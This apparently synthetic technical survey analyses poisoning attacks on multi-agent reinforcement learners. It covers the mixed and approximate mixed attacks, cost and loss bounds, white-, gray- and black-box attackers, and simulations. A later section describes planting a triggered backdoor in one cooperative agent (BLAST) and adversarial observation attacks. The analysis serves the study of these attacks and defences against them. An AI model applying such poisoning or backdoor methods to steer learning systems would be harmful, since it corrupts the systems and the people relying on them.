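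The number of altered rewards is of order $\sqrt K H^{\alpha}/\epsilon$, up to logarithmic factors. The total change is larger by roughly a factor of $H$, because each penalty has to cover all remaining steps. An earlier attack by Rakhsha and colleagues, designed for many learners at once, first estimated the transitions, and the amount of poisoning it needed grew linearly with time. The attack of Rangi and colleagues needs some prior information, including a limit $M$ on the size of the average rewards and a measure of their noise. Its penalties can also stay large for a long time, because an action that the agent never tries keeps its initial range from $-M$ to $M$, so the penalty can remain near $2M$ for every remaining step.

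### The mixed attack on several agents

The mixed attack of Liu and Lai applies the combined rule to each agent separately. The attacker leaves an agent alone if it chooses its target action. Otherwise it replaces that agent's action with the target action and that agent's reward with 0. The effect on a single step is as follows:

1. Obedient agents have already chosen their target actions and the attacker corrects the rest, so the environment always receives the target joint action.
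2. The next state has the distribution it would have under the target policy. No agent can steer the game towards better-paid states.
3. The environment pays every agent its reward for the target joint action. Obedient agents keep this reward, and deviating agents get 0.

In the post-attack game, agent $i$'s action-value is therefore

$$\tilde Q_{i,h}^{\pi}(s,\mathbf a)=\mathbb 1\big(a_i=\pi_{i,h}^\dagger(s)\big)\,R_{i,h}\big(s,\pi_h^\dagger(s)\big)+\sum_{s'}P_h\big(s'\mid s,\pi_h^\dagger(s)\big)\,\tilde V_{i,h+1}^{\pi}(s').$$

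The second term doesn't depend on $\mathbf a$. A deviation costs the agent its target reward for that step and changes nothing else.

The other agents' actions also no longer appear in the formula, so they don't affect agent $i$'s rewards or the states it meets. Each agent in effect faces a single-agent problem with fixed rules. The mixed attack therefore needs no counterpart to the extra condition in Theorem 4, which protects the d-portion attack against what other agents do later. The learners also need only an algorithm with sublinear regret in a fixed single-agent environment, so the hardness results for independent learning in Markov games are not an obstacle.

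Liu and Lai test their attacks on a two-step game with two agents. Play starts in $s_1$ and moves to $s_2$ or $s_3$ for the second step. Both agents always receive the same average reward:

| Choices | In $s_1$ | In $s_2$ | In $s_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| One defects | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Both defect | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

If both agents defect in $s_1$, play moves to $s_2$ with probability 0.9 and to $s_3$ with probability 0.1. After any other pair of actions, these probabilities are reversed.

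Suppose the attacker wants both agents to defect everywhere. If both obey, each earns 0.2 at the first step and an average of $0.9\times0.1+0.1\times0.9=0.18$ at the second, or 0.38 in total. Without an attack, an agent that cooperates alone in $s_1$ and defects afterwards would earn 1.32. An attacker who only cuts the first reward to zero reduces this to 0.82, because the deviation still makes $s_3$ likely. In the mixed attack, the attacker also replaces the agent's cooperation with defection, so play continues as it would have under the target policy and the deviating agent earns only 0.18, compared with 0.38 for obeying.

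The difference of 0.2 equals the target reward in $s_1$, and it is the same if the partner cooperates. At the second step, obeying is better by 0.1 in $s_2$ and by 0.9 in $s_3$.

### Theorems 7 and 8

According to Theorem 7, each agent's part of the target policy is its best response to any policies of the others, and the target policy is the only Nash equilibrium, correlated equilibrium and CCE. Uniqueness again requires the target policy to reach every state at every step, although the theorem's wording omits this condition. Under the mixed attack, the agents visit only the states that the target policy reaches, so they learn nothing about other states. In the two-state example, an agent that started every training episode in A would never see B, and if it reached B after the attack, it would not have learned to stay there.

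Liu and Lai also claim that no other policy is an $\epsilon$-approximate CCE for any $\epsilon$ below $R_{\min}$, the smallest average reward that the target policy gives any agent in any state at any step. This claim is too strong, even for policies that never play the target joint action. In the one-step game in which joint defection pays 0.1, a mediator could tell a randomly chosen agent to cooperate and the other to defect. Each agent would then earn 0.05 on average under the attack and could gain only 0.05 by committing to defection, which is below the $R_{\min}$ of 0.1. For policies that avoid the target joint action everywhere, the correct threshold is $HR_{\min}/m$, since at least one of the $m$ agents must deviate at each step.

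The cost bounds do not depend on that claim. Theorem 8 applies to agents whose regret is at most $R(T)$:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Loss1}]\le\frac{m\,R(T)}{R_{\min}},\qquad \mathbb E[\mathrm{Cost}]\le\frac{2m\,R(T)}{R_{\min}}.$$

These bounds follow from the earlier regret argument, with $R_{\min}$ as the advantage of the target action and a cost of at most 2 per deviation. The cost bound grows linearly with the number of agents, $m$. The corresponding bounds grow with $m^3$ for the d-portion attack and $m^2$ for the η-gap attack, because those attackers may interfere with every agent when only one deviates.

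An exact count gives a slightly better result. The attacker replaces one action for every non-target action, so the number of replacements equals Loss1. The reward it takes away each time is, on average, exactly what the agent lost by deviating, so the expected total reward removed equals the agents' combined regret:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Cost}]=\mathbb E[\mathrm{Loss1}]+\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Reg}_i\ \le\ m\,R(T)\left(1+\frac{1}{R_{\min}}\right).$$

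In the two-step game with joint defection as the target, $R_{\min}$ is 0.1. If each agent's regret is at most $\sqrt T$, Theorem 8 limits the cost to $40\sqrt T$, and the exact count limits it to $22\sqrt T$. Over ten million episodes ($T$ = 20 million steps), these limits are about 179,000 and 98,000.

### What the mixed attack requires

The attack requires every agent's target reward to be positive. If the reward for joint defection in $s_2$ were 0 instead of 0.1, an agent would receive 0 there whatever it did. It could then cooperate forever without regret, and the attacker would have to replace its action every time. Rangi and colleagues make the same assumption for a single agent and describe it as a way to avoid minor technicalities about ties.

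Small positive rewards cause trouble too. If regret is at most $\sqrt T$ and $R_{\min}$ is 0.1, the bound guarantees that an agent deviates in no more than 1% of its choices after a million steps. If $R_{\min}$ is 0.01, the same guarantee takes 100 million steps. Attackers who want to minimise an agent's reward are the most likely to meet this problem, because they tend to choose a target that gives that agent close to the minimum, which leaves little to take away when the agent deviates. If $R_{\min}$ is exactly zero, the attacker could use a shrinking bonus for target play, like the one Ma and colleagues use in one-shot games.

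The bound is pessimistic in one respect. $R_{\min}$ is a minimum over all states and steps, but the agents only visit those that the target policy reaches, so a low target reward anywhere else does not hurt the attack.

The attacker also has to control the actions and rewards of every agent. Suppose that in the two-step game the attacker controls both for agent 1 but only the rewards for agent 2. Agent 2 can then cooperate in $s_1$, accept a reward of 0 and collect 0.82 on average at the second step, which is more than the 0.38 it gets for obeying. If the attacker instead controls agent 2's actions but not its rewards, and always substitutes the target action, agent 2 earns the same whatever it chooses and never learns to defect.

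Rangi and colleagues describe their attacker as a "man in the middle" and give the example of poachers who interfere with drones patrolling a conservation area by falsifying both the commands and the feedback. A single hijacked connection might carry both for one drone, but if the drones in a fleet communicate separately, the attacker would have to hijack every connection.

The analysis also doesn't allow for failed interceptions. In the two-step game, an agent whose partner defects gets 0.18 if the attacker intercepts its cooperation in $s_1$ and 1.32 if the attacker misses it. Cooperating becomes worthwhile once the attacker misses more than about 18% of such deviations. The attack can therefore survive some failures in this game, but how many depends on how attractive the unaltered deviation is.

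Liu and Lai don't prove a lower bound on the attack cost for several agents. The single-agent argument also applies to games in which one agent's rewards and transitions don't depend on the other agents. An attack that has to work in every game and against every learner with regret of order $\sqrt T$ therefore has an attack cost of at least order $\sqrt T$. Neither paper settles how fast the attack cost must grow with the number of agents, or as $R_{\min}$ shrinks.

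### The simulations

Liu and Lai ran the d-portion, η-gap and mixed attacks on V-learning agents for ten million episodes of the two-step game. Simulation is useful here because the proven bound for V-learning is loose. For the mixed attack with joint defection as the target, the bound is roughly 80 million non-target actions per agent, but each agent takes only 20 million actions in all.

In Case 1, the attacker wants both agents to defect in every state. The cost and loss of the mixed attack grew sublinearly, while those of the other two attacks grew linearly. This agrees with the impossibility theorems, but the linear curves are weaker evidence than the theorems. In $s_1$ and $s_2$, no joint action is worse than joint defection, so the d-portion attack has no punishment to send there, and the paper does not specify what the d-portion attacker sent instead. Simulating one improvised rule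 could not show that every other rule fails, whereas Theorem 1 covers all fixed rules that only replace actions.

In Case 2, the attacker wants the agents to cooperate in $s_1$ and $s_2$ and to defect in $s_3$. All three attacks now had sublinear cost and loss. Liu and Lai call this consistent with their analysis, but for the d-portion attack that depends on which part of the analysis one means. The table shows the value of the target and of the punishment in each state, assuming the agents follow the target policy afterwards.

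| State | Target | Value | Punishment | Value | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $s_1$ | both cooperate | 1.91 | both defect | 1.19 | 0.72 |
| $s_2$ | both cooperate | 1 | both defect | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $s_3$ | both defect | 0.9 | one defects | 0.5 | 0.4 |

The gaps satisfy Condition 1 but not the extra condition in Theorem 4. The theorem therefore does not apply to Case 2, and the d-portion curve is not evidence for or against the theorem.

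The curve follows from a direct calculation. With two agents, each deviation moves a quarter of the probability from the target to the punishment. In $s_1$, the punishment lowers an agent's immediate reward by 0.8 but raises the probability of reaching $s_2$ by 0.8. For an agent that obeys at the second step, $s_2$ is worth at most 1 and $s_3$ at least 0.8, whatever its partner does. The higher chance of reaching $s_2$ therefore adds at most $0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$, so the punishment lowers the agent's total reward by at least 0.64. Deviating in $s_1$ lowers its expected total reward by at least a quarter of that, or 0.16. At the second step, deviating lowers its expected reward by 0.225 in $s_2$ and 0.1 in $s_3$.

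The target action is strictly dominant by at least 0.1, so the regret argument limits the d-portion attack's loss to $20R(T)$ without Theorem 4. For the mixed attack, $R_{\min}$ is 0.9 in this case and the limit is about $2.2R(T)$. Testing whether Theorem 4's extra condition matters would require a game in which, unlike in Case 2, the partner's later deviations can make obeying at the first step a mistake.

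## White-box, gray-box and black-box attackers

An attacker needs only a target policy and the lowest permitted reward for the mixed attack, but needs complete knowledge of the game for the d-portion attack. Liu and Lai call their three levels of attacker knowledge white-box, gray-box and black-box. Other papers use these terms differently, so results about "black-box attackers" are easy to misread.

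### What an attacker can know

Four kinds of knowledge matter in this literature:

- the game, meaning its average rewards and transition probabilities
- the learning algorithm that the agents run
- the parameters of the agents' policies, such as the weights of a neural network
- the target policy

An attacker can have a goal, expressed as its own reward function $R_\dagger$, without having a target policy. To work out the best target policy from $R_\dagger$, the attacker needs knowledge of the game.

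The white-box attacker of Liu and Lai knows the game. If it starts with a reward function $R_\dagger$ instead of a target policy, it can calculate the best policy for $R_\dagger$ by working backwards from the last step and use that as its target, so the two goals are equivalent. The gray-box attacker knows neither the game nor the learning algorithm, but it has a target policy. The black-box attacker has only a reward function, and it learns the reward for a joint action by receiving it after the step. Loss1 doesn't suit this attacker because it counts departures from a target policy, and the attacker has none.

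| Attacker | Game | Learning algorithm | Target policy | Suitable loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-box | known | not needed | given, or calculated from $R_\dagger$ | Loss1, or Loss2 with $R_\dagger$ |
| Gray-box | unknown | unknown | given | Loss1, or Loss2 with $R_\dagger$ |
| Black-box | unknown | unknown | not given | Loss2 |

The terms white-box, gray-box and black-box describe what an attacker knows at the start, not what it can observe or change. All three attackers see every state, action and reward during play, and none needs the agents' policy parameters. The black-box attacker must also know the number of states, the number of joint actions and the episode length, because its calculations use them.

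Although these attackers don't need to know the agents' learning algorithm, knowing it can help. Zhang and colleagues (2020) analysed an attacker who adapts its reward changes to a Q-learning agent's current value estimates. According to *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning* (Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues, 2021), such an attacker can enforce its target exponentially faster than one that ignores the learning process.

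### How the names shift

Rakhsha and colleagues call their attacker black-box because it knows neither the environment nor the learners' algorithms. Their example is a seller who posts fake reviews on a shopping site without knowing how the site ranks products. But this attacker starts with a target policy, which makes it gray-box by the 2023 definitions. The same applies to the black-box attacker in Liu and Lai's 2021 paper, which uses the LCB-H attack. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026), a paper on learning from human preferences, uses the more specific term "dynamics-agnostic" for both settings, because the attacker must learn how to attack from interaction.

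Papers on trained agents often define white-box and black-box by the attacker's access to the policy. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2025), in *Constrained Black-Box Attacks Against Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study attackers who disturb what trained agents observe. Their white-box attacker can read the architecture and parameters of the agents' policies, and their black-box attacker can read neither. An attacker could therefore know the game perfectly and still be black-box. They list Liu and Lai (2023) as black-box work, although one of that paper's three attackers knows the complete game.

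| Paper and its own term | Game | Policy parameters | Target policy | 2023 term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and Lai, 2021: white-box | known | may be known | given | white-box |
| Liu and Lai, 2021: black-box | unknown | unknown | given | gray-box |
| Rakhsha and colleagues: black-box | unknown | unknown | given | gray-box |
| Andam and colleagues: white-box | not part of the definition | known | none | no equivalent |
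| Andam and colleagues: black-box | not part of the definition | unknown | none | no equivalent |

From here on, the terms have their 2023 meanings.

### How a black-box attacker finds a target

Liu and Lai call their black-box attack the approximate mixed attack. For the first $\tau$ episodes, the attacker explores. It replaces the agents' actions with joint actions it wants to test, and it gives every agent a reward of 1 whatever happens. It then chooses the policy that looks best for its own purposes and uses the mixed attack to teach the agents that policy. (The printed rule for the second phase leaves a deviating agent's action unchanged. This must be a misprint, since the text describes the phase as the same as the mixed attack.)

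During exploration, the attacker records how often it has tried each joint action in each state at each step, what reward it received and which state came next. From these records it calculates an upper and a lower estimate of the total reward it can still earn in the episode. The upper estimate starts at $H$ and the lower at 0. Each episode of Algorithm 1 runs as follows:

1. The attacker updates its estimates, starting from the last step. The upper estimate for a joint action is the attacker's average reward so far, plus the expected upper estimate for the next state, plus a margin $B(N)$. The lower estimate uses the next state's lower estimate and subtracts the margin.
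2. In each state, the attacker selects the joint action with the highest upper estimate. These selections form its policy for the episode.
3. It calculates the average gap between the upper and lower estimates at the start of an episode, and adds an allowance for not knowing how often each starting state occurs. If the result is the smallest so far, it stores the policy as its best candidate.
4. It plays the policy by overriding all the agents' actions, records its own rewards and the states that follow, and changes every agent's reward to 1.

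After $\tau$ episodes, the stored candidate becomes the target policy $\pi^\dagger$. The margin is

$$B(N)=(H\sqrt S+1)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2AH\tau/\delta)}{2N}},$$

where $N$ is the number of times the attacker has tried the joint action in that state and step, $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of joint actions, and $\delta$ sets the permitted chance of error. As in the LCB-H attack, the margin makes the attacker test actions it has rarely tried, but here it is looking for the best joint action, not the worst action.

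Suppose a one-step game gives each agent a reward of 1 if both cooperate, 0.1 if both defect and 0.5 if their actions differ. The attacker wants to hurt agent 1, so it sets its own reward to one minus agent 1's. While the attacker is testing joint defection, both agents choose to cooperate. It changes both actions to defection, the environment gives each agent 0.1, and the attacker records a reward of 0.9 for itself. It then raises both agents' rewards to 1. The attacker has changed two actions and altered the rewards by a total of 1.8, and both agents record a reward of 1 for cooperating.

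The constant reward keeps the agents from learning anything that the attacker would later have to reverse. If the attacker left the true rewards in place, the agents would attribute the results of its tests to their own choices. With a reward of 1 at every step, V-learning's value estimates stay at their maximum, and its bandit algorithm receives the same loss for every action. The action probabilities may drift by chance, but no action has a systematic advantage when the second phase begins.

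### How good the estimated target is

Lemma 1 limits how much worse the estimated target can be than the attacker's best policy $\pi^*$. With probability at least $1-5\delta$,

$$\mathbb E_{s_1}\big[V_{\dagger,1}^{\pi^*}(s_1)-V_{\dagger,1}^{\pi^\dagger}(s_1)\big]\ \le\ 2H^2S\sqrt{\frac{2A\log(2SAH\tau/\delta)}{\tau}}.$$

The average on the left is over the game's starting states. With high probability, the upper estimate is at least the value of the best policy, and the lower estimate is at most the value of the policy the attacker is playing, so the gap between the estimates bounds how far that policy falls short of the best one. After $N$ trials of a joint action, its margin is proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. The sum of these margins over $\tau$ episodes grows like $\sqrt\tau$, so the average gap shrinks like $1/\sqrt\tau$. The attacker stores the policy with the smallest gap, which can't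 exceed the average.

Halving the bound takes about four times as much exploration. The number of agents matters more, because the attacker has to compare joint actions, which a V-learning agent does not. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. Exploration must grow in proportion to $S^2A$ for a fixed guarantee, ignoring the logarithm.

A gray-box attacker doesn't need this search because it is told in advance which joint actions are good for it.

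### Why the attacker explores for $K^{2/3}$ episodes

Theorem 9 adds up the loss and cost of both phases when the agents use V-learning:

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Loss2}]\le H\tau+\frac{40m}{R_{\min}}\sqrt{H^9ASK\iota}+2H^2SK\sqrt{\frac{2A\iota}{\tau}},$$

$$\mathbb E[\mathrm{Cost}]\le 2mH\tau+\frac{80}{R_{\min}}\sqrt{H^5ASK\iota}.$$

Here $\iota=\log(mHSAK/\delta)$, and $R_{\min}$ is the smallest average reward that the estimated target gives any agent. Liu and Lai assume $R_{\min}$ is positive. A gray-box attacker can take $R_{\min}$ into account when choosing a target, but a black-box attacker has to accept whatever target its search finds.

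The first term of the loss covers exploration, when the attacker can lose up to $H$ per episode because of the agents' policies. The second covers the agents' deviations after exploration. The third is the shortfall from Lemma 1, which applies in every episode even if the agents never deviate. The first term of the cost bound allows for one replaced action and a reward change of 1 for every agent at every step of exploration.

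In the printed bounds, the second term of the cost should have an extra factor of $m$, because the proof bounds one agent's deviations and then sums over all agents. The second term of the loss appears to be too large by a factor of $H$, because the proof multiplies by the episode length once more than its count of deviations requires. Neither correction changes how the bounds grow with $K$.

A longer exploration phase raises the first loss term and lowers the third. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the first grows like $\tau$ and the third like $K/\sqrt\tau$. For a million episodes:

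| Episodes of exploration | Loss during exploration | Loss from an imperfect target |
|---|---|---|
| $K^{1/2}$ = 1,000 | 1,000 | 31,600 |
| $K^{2/3}$ = 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| $K^{3/4}$ = 31,600 | 31,600 | 5,600 |

The two terms grow at the same rate when $\tau=K^{2/3}$, and any other power of $K$ makes one of them grow faster. The deviations after exploration add only order $\sqrt K$, so total loss and total cost are both of order $K^{2/3}$, up to logarithmic factors.

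The theorem also covers V-learning's final policy, which replays policies from its training history. Under the attacker's reward function, this policy falls short of the best one by at most order $K^{-1/3}$. Part of the shortfall arises because V-learning may replay a policy from the exploration phase, before the attacker started teaching the target.

Liu and Lai prove the result for V-learning rather than for all no-regret learners because the attacker changes its rule after episode $\tau$, and V-learning's bandit algorithm keeps its guarantee despite that change. All actions are equally good during exploration and the target action is best afterwards, so the target action is the best fixed choice over the whole run. The bandit guarantee therefore limits how often the agents choose any other action.

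A simpler learner might also adapt. Suppose an agent averages all past rewards equally and has received 1 from a non-target action 1,000 times. If that action now gives 0 and the target gives 0.5, another 1,000 tries bring the non-target action's average down to 0.5. The number of extra deviations is then roughly proportional to the length of exploration, which is sublinear. This calculation suggests, but doesn't prove, that the attack doesn't depend on every detail of V-learning.

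In an easy game, the attacker needs much less exploration. In the one-step example, joint defection is worth 0.4 more to the attacker than any other joint action. With $\delta=0.05$, the attacker's confidence bounds let it test other joint actions in at most about 900 of 10,000 exploration rounds. The remaining rounds only confirm what it has already found. The $K^{2/3}$ schedule protects against games in which two policies are so close in value that the attacker needs a very long time to tell them apart.

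### U2: exploring across several learners

Rakhsha and colleagues also separate exploration from attack, but their U2 attacker can change only rewards. It faces $L$ single learners, one after another, and each spends $T$ steps in the same environment. The setting resembles a series of virtual assistants that each start learning from scratch. The attacker uses the first few learners to explore the environment, then poisons the rest.

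Since U2 can't override actions, it has to make the learners try every action. It replaces each reward with the result of a fair coin toss, 0 or 1, whatever the learner does. All actions are then equally good, but a learner can't know this without testing them. If it rarely tried some action, it would see almost the same data whether that action was slightly better or slightly worse than the others, and its choice would be wrong in one of the two cases. A learner that reliably finds nearly optimal policies must therefore try every action in every state. Constant rewards of 1 would not force a learner to do this if it knew that 1 was the maximum, because it could stop at the first action it tried. Constant rewards work for Liu and Lai because their attacker chooses the joint actions.

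After each exploratory learner, the attacker calculates which rewards and transition probabilities are plausible given the data. It stops exploring when its uncertainty would raise the penalty for any action by no more than a chosen margin. From then on, it leaves target actions alone and subtracts a penalty from the reward for each non-target action $a$ in state $s$:

$$\Big[Q_{\mathrm{high}}^\dagger(s,a)-V_{\mathrm{low}}^\dagger(s)+\frac{\epsilon}{\mu_{\mathrm{low}}(s)}\Big]^+.$$

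The superscript plus sign means a negative result counts as zero. The formula combines the highest plausible value of deviating with the lowest plausible value of obeying. The last term makes the target better by at least $\epsilon$ overall. Its denominator is the lowest plausible share of time that an agent deviating in $s$ would spend there, since a mistake in a rarely visited state has little effect on total reward.

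In the earlier example with three actions, the average rewards are 0.9 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.2 for C, and the attacker's target is B. An attacker who knows these averages subtracts $0.4+\epsilon$ from A's reward. An attacker who knows each average only to within 0.05 has to allow for A averaging 0.95 and B averaging 0.45, and so subtracts $0.5+\epsilon$. C needs no penalty if $\epsilon$ is small.

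Rakhsha and colleagues measure the average attack cost per step, including a fixed amount for each non-target action. They prove a bound in which exploration adds a term of order $k_0/L$, up to a logarithmic factor, where the number of exploratory learners $k_0$ grows like $\log L$. The rest of the bound is the same as for an attacker who knows the environment, except for the chosen margin in the size of the penalty. The average cost goes to zero as both $T$ and $L$ grow, but if $L$ is fixed, the exploration term doesn't shrink as $T$ grows.

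The approximate mixed attack therefore suits a different situation, in which the same agents keep learning and the attacker has no earlier learners to experiment on. The black-box attacker must also search for a target, whereas U2 starts with one and searches for penalties large enough to enforce it. U2 assumes that every policy visits every state with positive probability. It also doesn't keep altered rewards within the original range, so the limits on bounded reward poisoning don't apply to it.

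### What knowledge and control each contribute

The table compares the bounds for Liu and Lai's four attacks. The first three assume that each agent's regret is at most $R(T)$. The η-gap attack changes only rewards. In games with several steps, it needs Liu and Lai's Condition 2, which requires the target reward at step $h$ to be at least $\eta+(H-h)\Delta_R$, where $\Delta_R$ is the difference between the highest and lowest average rewards in the game. The attacker can then lower an agent's reward by enough to outweigh anything the agent might gain in later steps.

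| Attack | Changes | Needs to know | Main conditions | Loss bound | Cost bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d-portion | actions | game and target | Condition 1 and the extra condition of Theorem 4 | $2m^2R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ | $2m^3R(T)/\Delta_{\min}$ |
| η-gap | rewards | game and target | Condition 2 | $mR(T)/\eta$ | $m^2R(T)/\eta$ |
| Mixed | both | target | $R_{\min}>0$ | $mR(T)/R_{\min}$ | $2mR(T)/R_{\min}$ |
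| Approximate mixed | both | its own reward as play proceeds | $R_{\min}>0$, V-learning agents | order $K^{2/3}$ | order $K^{2/3}$ |

The loss is Loss1 in the first three rows and Loss2 in the last. Condition 2 is hard to meet in long episodes. In a ten-step episode, the target reward at the first step must be at least nine times $\Delta_R$. Since no average reward exceeds 1, all average rewards in the game must lie within about 0.11 of each other.

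Being able to change both actions and rewards can matter more to an attacker than knowing the game. The next table applies the cost bounds to games from earlier sections, assuming a million steps and regret of at most $\sqrt T$. "None" means that no fixed rule of that kind can be both efficient and successful, even if the attacker knows the game completely.

| Game and target | Actions only, white-box | Rewards only, white-box | Both, gray-box |
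|---|---|---|---|
| One step; agent 1 cooperates, agent 2 defects | 40,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| One step; both defect | none | 40,000 | 40,000 |
| Two steps; both defect everywhere | none | none | 40,000 |

In the last row, a white-box attacker can use its complete knowledge only to predict that its attack will fail. The gray-box attacker succeeds without that knowledge, although it couldn't check in advance whether poisoning actions alone or rewards alone would be enough.

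Knowledge is still useful to an attacker with full control. Most importantly, the attacker can calculate its best target. It can also check beforehand that every target reward is positive, predict the attack cost, and find out whether controlling only actions or only rewards would be enough.

The bound on the attack cost grows faster with the number of episodes $K$ when the attacker has no target. If a gray-box attacker uses the mixed attack on V-learning agents, the exploration terms in the proof of Theorem 9 disappear, leaving a bound of order $K^{1/2}$. For a black-box attacker, the bound is of order $K^{2/3}$. Ignoring constants, the black-box bound is larger by a factor of $K^{1/6}$, which is 10 after a million episodes and 100 after a trillion. Not knowing the game has a much smaller effect when the target is known. The mixed attack doesn't require knowledge of the game, and for LCB-H,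 not having it adds only a logarithmic search term to the bound.

These are upper bounds for particular attacks. Liu and Lai don't prove that every black-box attacker needs $K^{2/3}$. A better attacker might keep exploring while it attacks, and Rakhsha and colleagues suggest moving between exploration and attack more adaptively. But if the agents are still learning, each change of target would make some of their earlier training useless to the attacker.

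### The three-robot simulation

Liu and Lai compared the mixed and approximate mixed attacks on three recycling robots that collect cans. Each robot's battery is either high or low, which gives eight states, and each robot has two possible actions, which gives eight joint actions. The average rewards are as follows:

| Battery | Action | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| High | wait | 0.4 |
| High | search | 0.2 plus an equal share of 0.9 |
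| Low | return to change the battery, collecting cans on the way | 0.2 |
| Low | wait | 0.3 |

An episode has six steps, of which the first three represent daytime and the last three represent night. A robot that searches runs its battery low with probability 0.3 in the daytime and 0.7 at night. The robots used V-learning for ten million episodes.

In one experiment the attacker wanted to maximise the first robot's reward, and in the other to minimise the rewards of the second and third robots. The gray-box attacker received the best target policy for each aim. The black-box attacker received only a reward function, which was the first robot's reward for the first aim and one minus the average reward of the second and third robots for the second aim.

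Even in this small game, the attacker can't find the best target from the rewards alone. Suppose all batteries are high and the attacker wants to hurt the second and third robots. At the last step it should make them wait, since waiting gives a reward of 0.4 and searching gives at least 0.5. Assuming a waiting robot keeps its charge, the attacker should make all three robots search one step earlier. Each then gets 0.5, but 70% of the time the battery runs low and the attacker can limit that robot's reward to 0.2 at the last step. The expected total is 0.76, compared with 0.8 for waiting twice. An attacker who didn't know how searching affects the battery would miss this.

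The cost and loss of both attacks grew sublinearly for both aims, and the black-box attacker nearly matched the gray-box attacker. The search can therefore work well in practice, at least in a game with eight joint actions. Liu and Lai don't say how long exploration lasted. If it lasted $K^{2/3}$ episodes, or about 46,000, the attacker collected an average of 725 observations for each combination of state, step and joint action. The game falls slightly outside their theory because a robot that searches alone earns an average reward of 1.1, and the theory caps average rewards at 1.

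Theorem 9 can't explain this success, because its loss bound is far above the largest possible loss. The following breakdown of the bound assumes $\tau=K^{2/3}$, $\delta=0.05$ and the theory's limit of 1 on the attacker's reward per step. It uses $R_{\min}=0.3$, the most favourable value possible, since a robot with a low battery can't earn more than that on average. $A$ is 2 for the agents' deviations, because each copy of V-learning chooses only between its own robot's actions.

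| Part of the loss bound | Value |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 0.28 million |
| Deviations after exploration | about 80 billion |
| Imperfect target | about 550 million |
| Largest possible loss | 60 million |

Even without the apparent extra factor of $H$, the term for the deviations would be 13 billion. The term for the imperfect target is too large by itself, because Lemma 1 only limits the estimated target's shortfall to about 48 per episode, while the attacker's reward per episode is at most 6. Longer exploration doesn't solve the problem, since the exploration and imperfect-target terms add up to at least 83 million. Reaching that minimum takes about 4.6 million episodes of exploration, almost half the run. The cost bound is also uninformative, because it is about 1.5 billion even without the missing factor of $m$, while the attack cost can't exceed 360 million.

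The constants get worse with more robots. Ten robots of the same kind would have 1,024 states and 1,024 joint actions, each 128 times as many as with three robots. By the $S^2A$ rule, Lemma 1 would require about two million times as much exploration for the same guarantee.

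## Deep learning agents, detection and robust learners

The cost bounds for action and reward poisoning apply to agents with proven regret bounds and an attacker who controls the channel between every agent and the environment. They also assume that nobody checks that channel and that the learners have no defences. Any of these assumptions can fail in practice, sometimes to the attacker's advantage.

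### Agents without regret guarantees

Large multi-agent systems mostly use deep reinforcement learning, in which neural networks represent the agents' policies or value estimates. These agents generally have no regret guarantee, so they may abandon a lower-reward action quickly, slowly or never, and the theory does not bound the attacker's cost or loss.

Some common training methods hinder the attacker. Many deep agents choose a random action in a small, fixed share of steps to keep exploring. If that share is 5% and the agent has two actions, an agent that has fully learned the target still picks the other action in 2.5% of steps. The mixed attack would replace 25,000 of the agent's actions in every million steps, so the number of replacements would grow linearly with training time. If the attacker left these random choices unchanged, the agent would receive the true reward for deviating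 and might unlearn the target.

Experience replay can help the attacker, because agents that use it store past steps in memory and train on them repeatedly. A changed reward adds to the attack cost once, but the agent may learn from it many times.

Cooperative deep learners also often train on a single team reward, whereas the mixed attack sets each agent's reward separately. If the attacker cut the team reward to zero whenever any agent deviated, an agent whose partner had deviated would get zero whatever it did. The attacker could instead multiply the target reward by the fraction of agents that obeyed. In the one-step game where joint defection has a reward of 0.1, the team would get 0.1 if both agents defect, 0.05 if one does and 0 if neither does. Each agent then gains 0.05 by defecting, half as much as under the original attack, so a given regret bound allows twice as many deviations.

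### Poisoning deep agents during training

In *Model and Method*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2022) reported an early experiment on cooperative deep learners. They contaminated action sampling, the step at which an agent draws an action from its policy. They argued that attacks on agents that have finished training can exaggerate the danger, because those agents cannot adapt. They limited the attacker's budget so that the other agents could not distinguish the attack from ordinary exploration. They derived two attacks by modelling how altered actions change the stored experience and, through it, the team's performance. Both attacks seriously damaged learning by upsetting the balance between trying new actions and using good ones.

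This attacker only wants the team to do badly, which many joint policies would achieve. The experiments therefore show that small disturbances during training can harm neural-network teams, but not that an attacker can make a team learn a particular joint policy.

*BLAST* (2025) installs a chosen behaviour, but in one agent only. The attack creates a backdoor whose trigger is a pattern of behaviour over space and time. The attacker starts with a normally trained agent and retrains it alongside teammates whose policies stay fixed:

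1. In a chosen share $p$ of episodes, the attacker plants the trigger.
2. When the trigger appears, the attacker alters the agent's reward for the next $L$ steps.
3. The attacker stores poisoned and clean episodes separately, and draws training data from the poisoned set with probability $p$.

The agent learns from the clean episodes to play normally when the trigger is absent. The attacker designs the altered rewards so that this one agent can make the whole team fail.

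The journal version (2026) tests the attack on three deep learning algorithms (VDN, QMIX and MAPPO), in a StarCraft combat simulation and a pursuit game, and against three existing defences. It reports a high success rate and little change in the agent's normal performance. However, the attacker runs the agent's training, which gives it more control than intercepting messages would. The teammates also don't learn during the attack, so the experiments don't show whether several deep learning agents that adapt to one another would settle on an attacker's target.

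### When learning has stopped

Andam and colleagues tested two test-time attacks on 22 cooperative tasks. Both attacks add small errors, each with a fixed size limit, to what trained agents observe. The Misalign attack trains a neural network to predict each agent's observation from the observations of the others. It then searches for errors that make these predictions as bad as possible, so that the agents form conflicting pictures of their surroundings. For example, two robots that have to intercept a target together might see it in different places. The Hadamard attack uses a fixed mathematical pattern to push the agents' observations in mutually perpendicular directions, without reading the observations.

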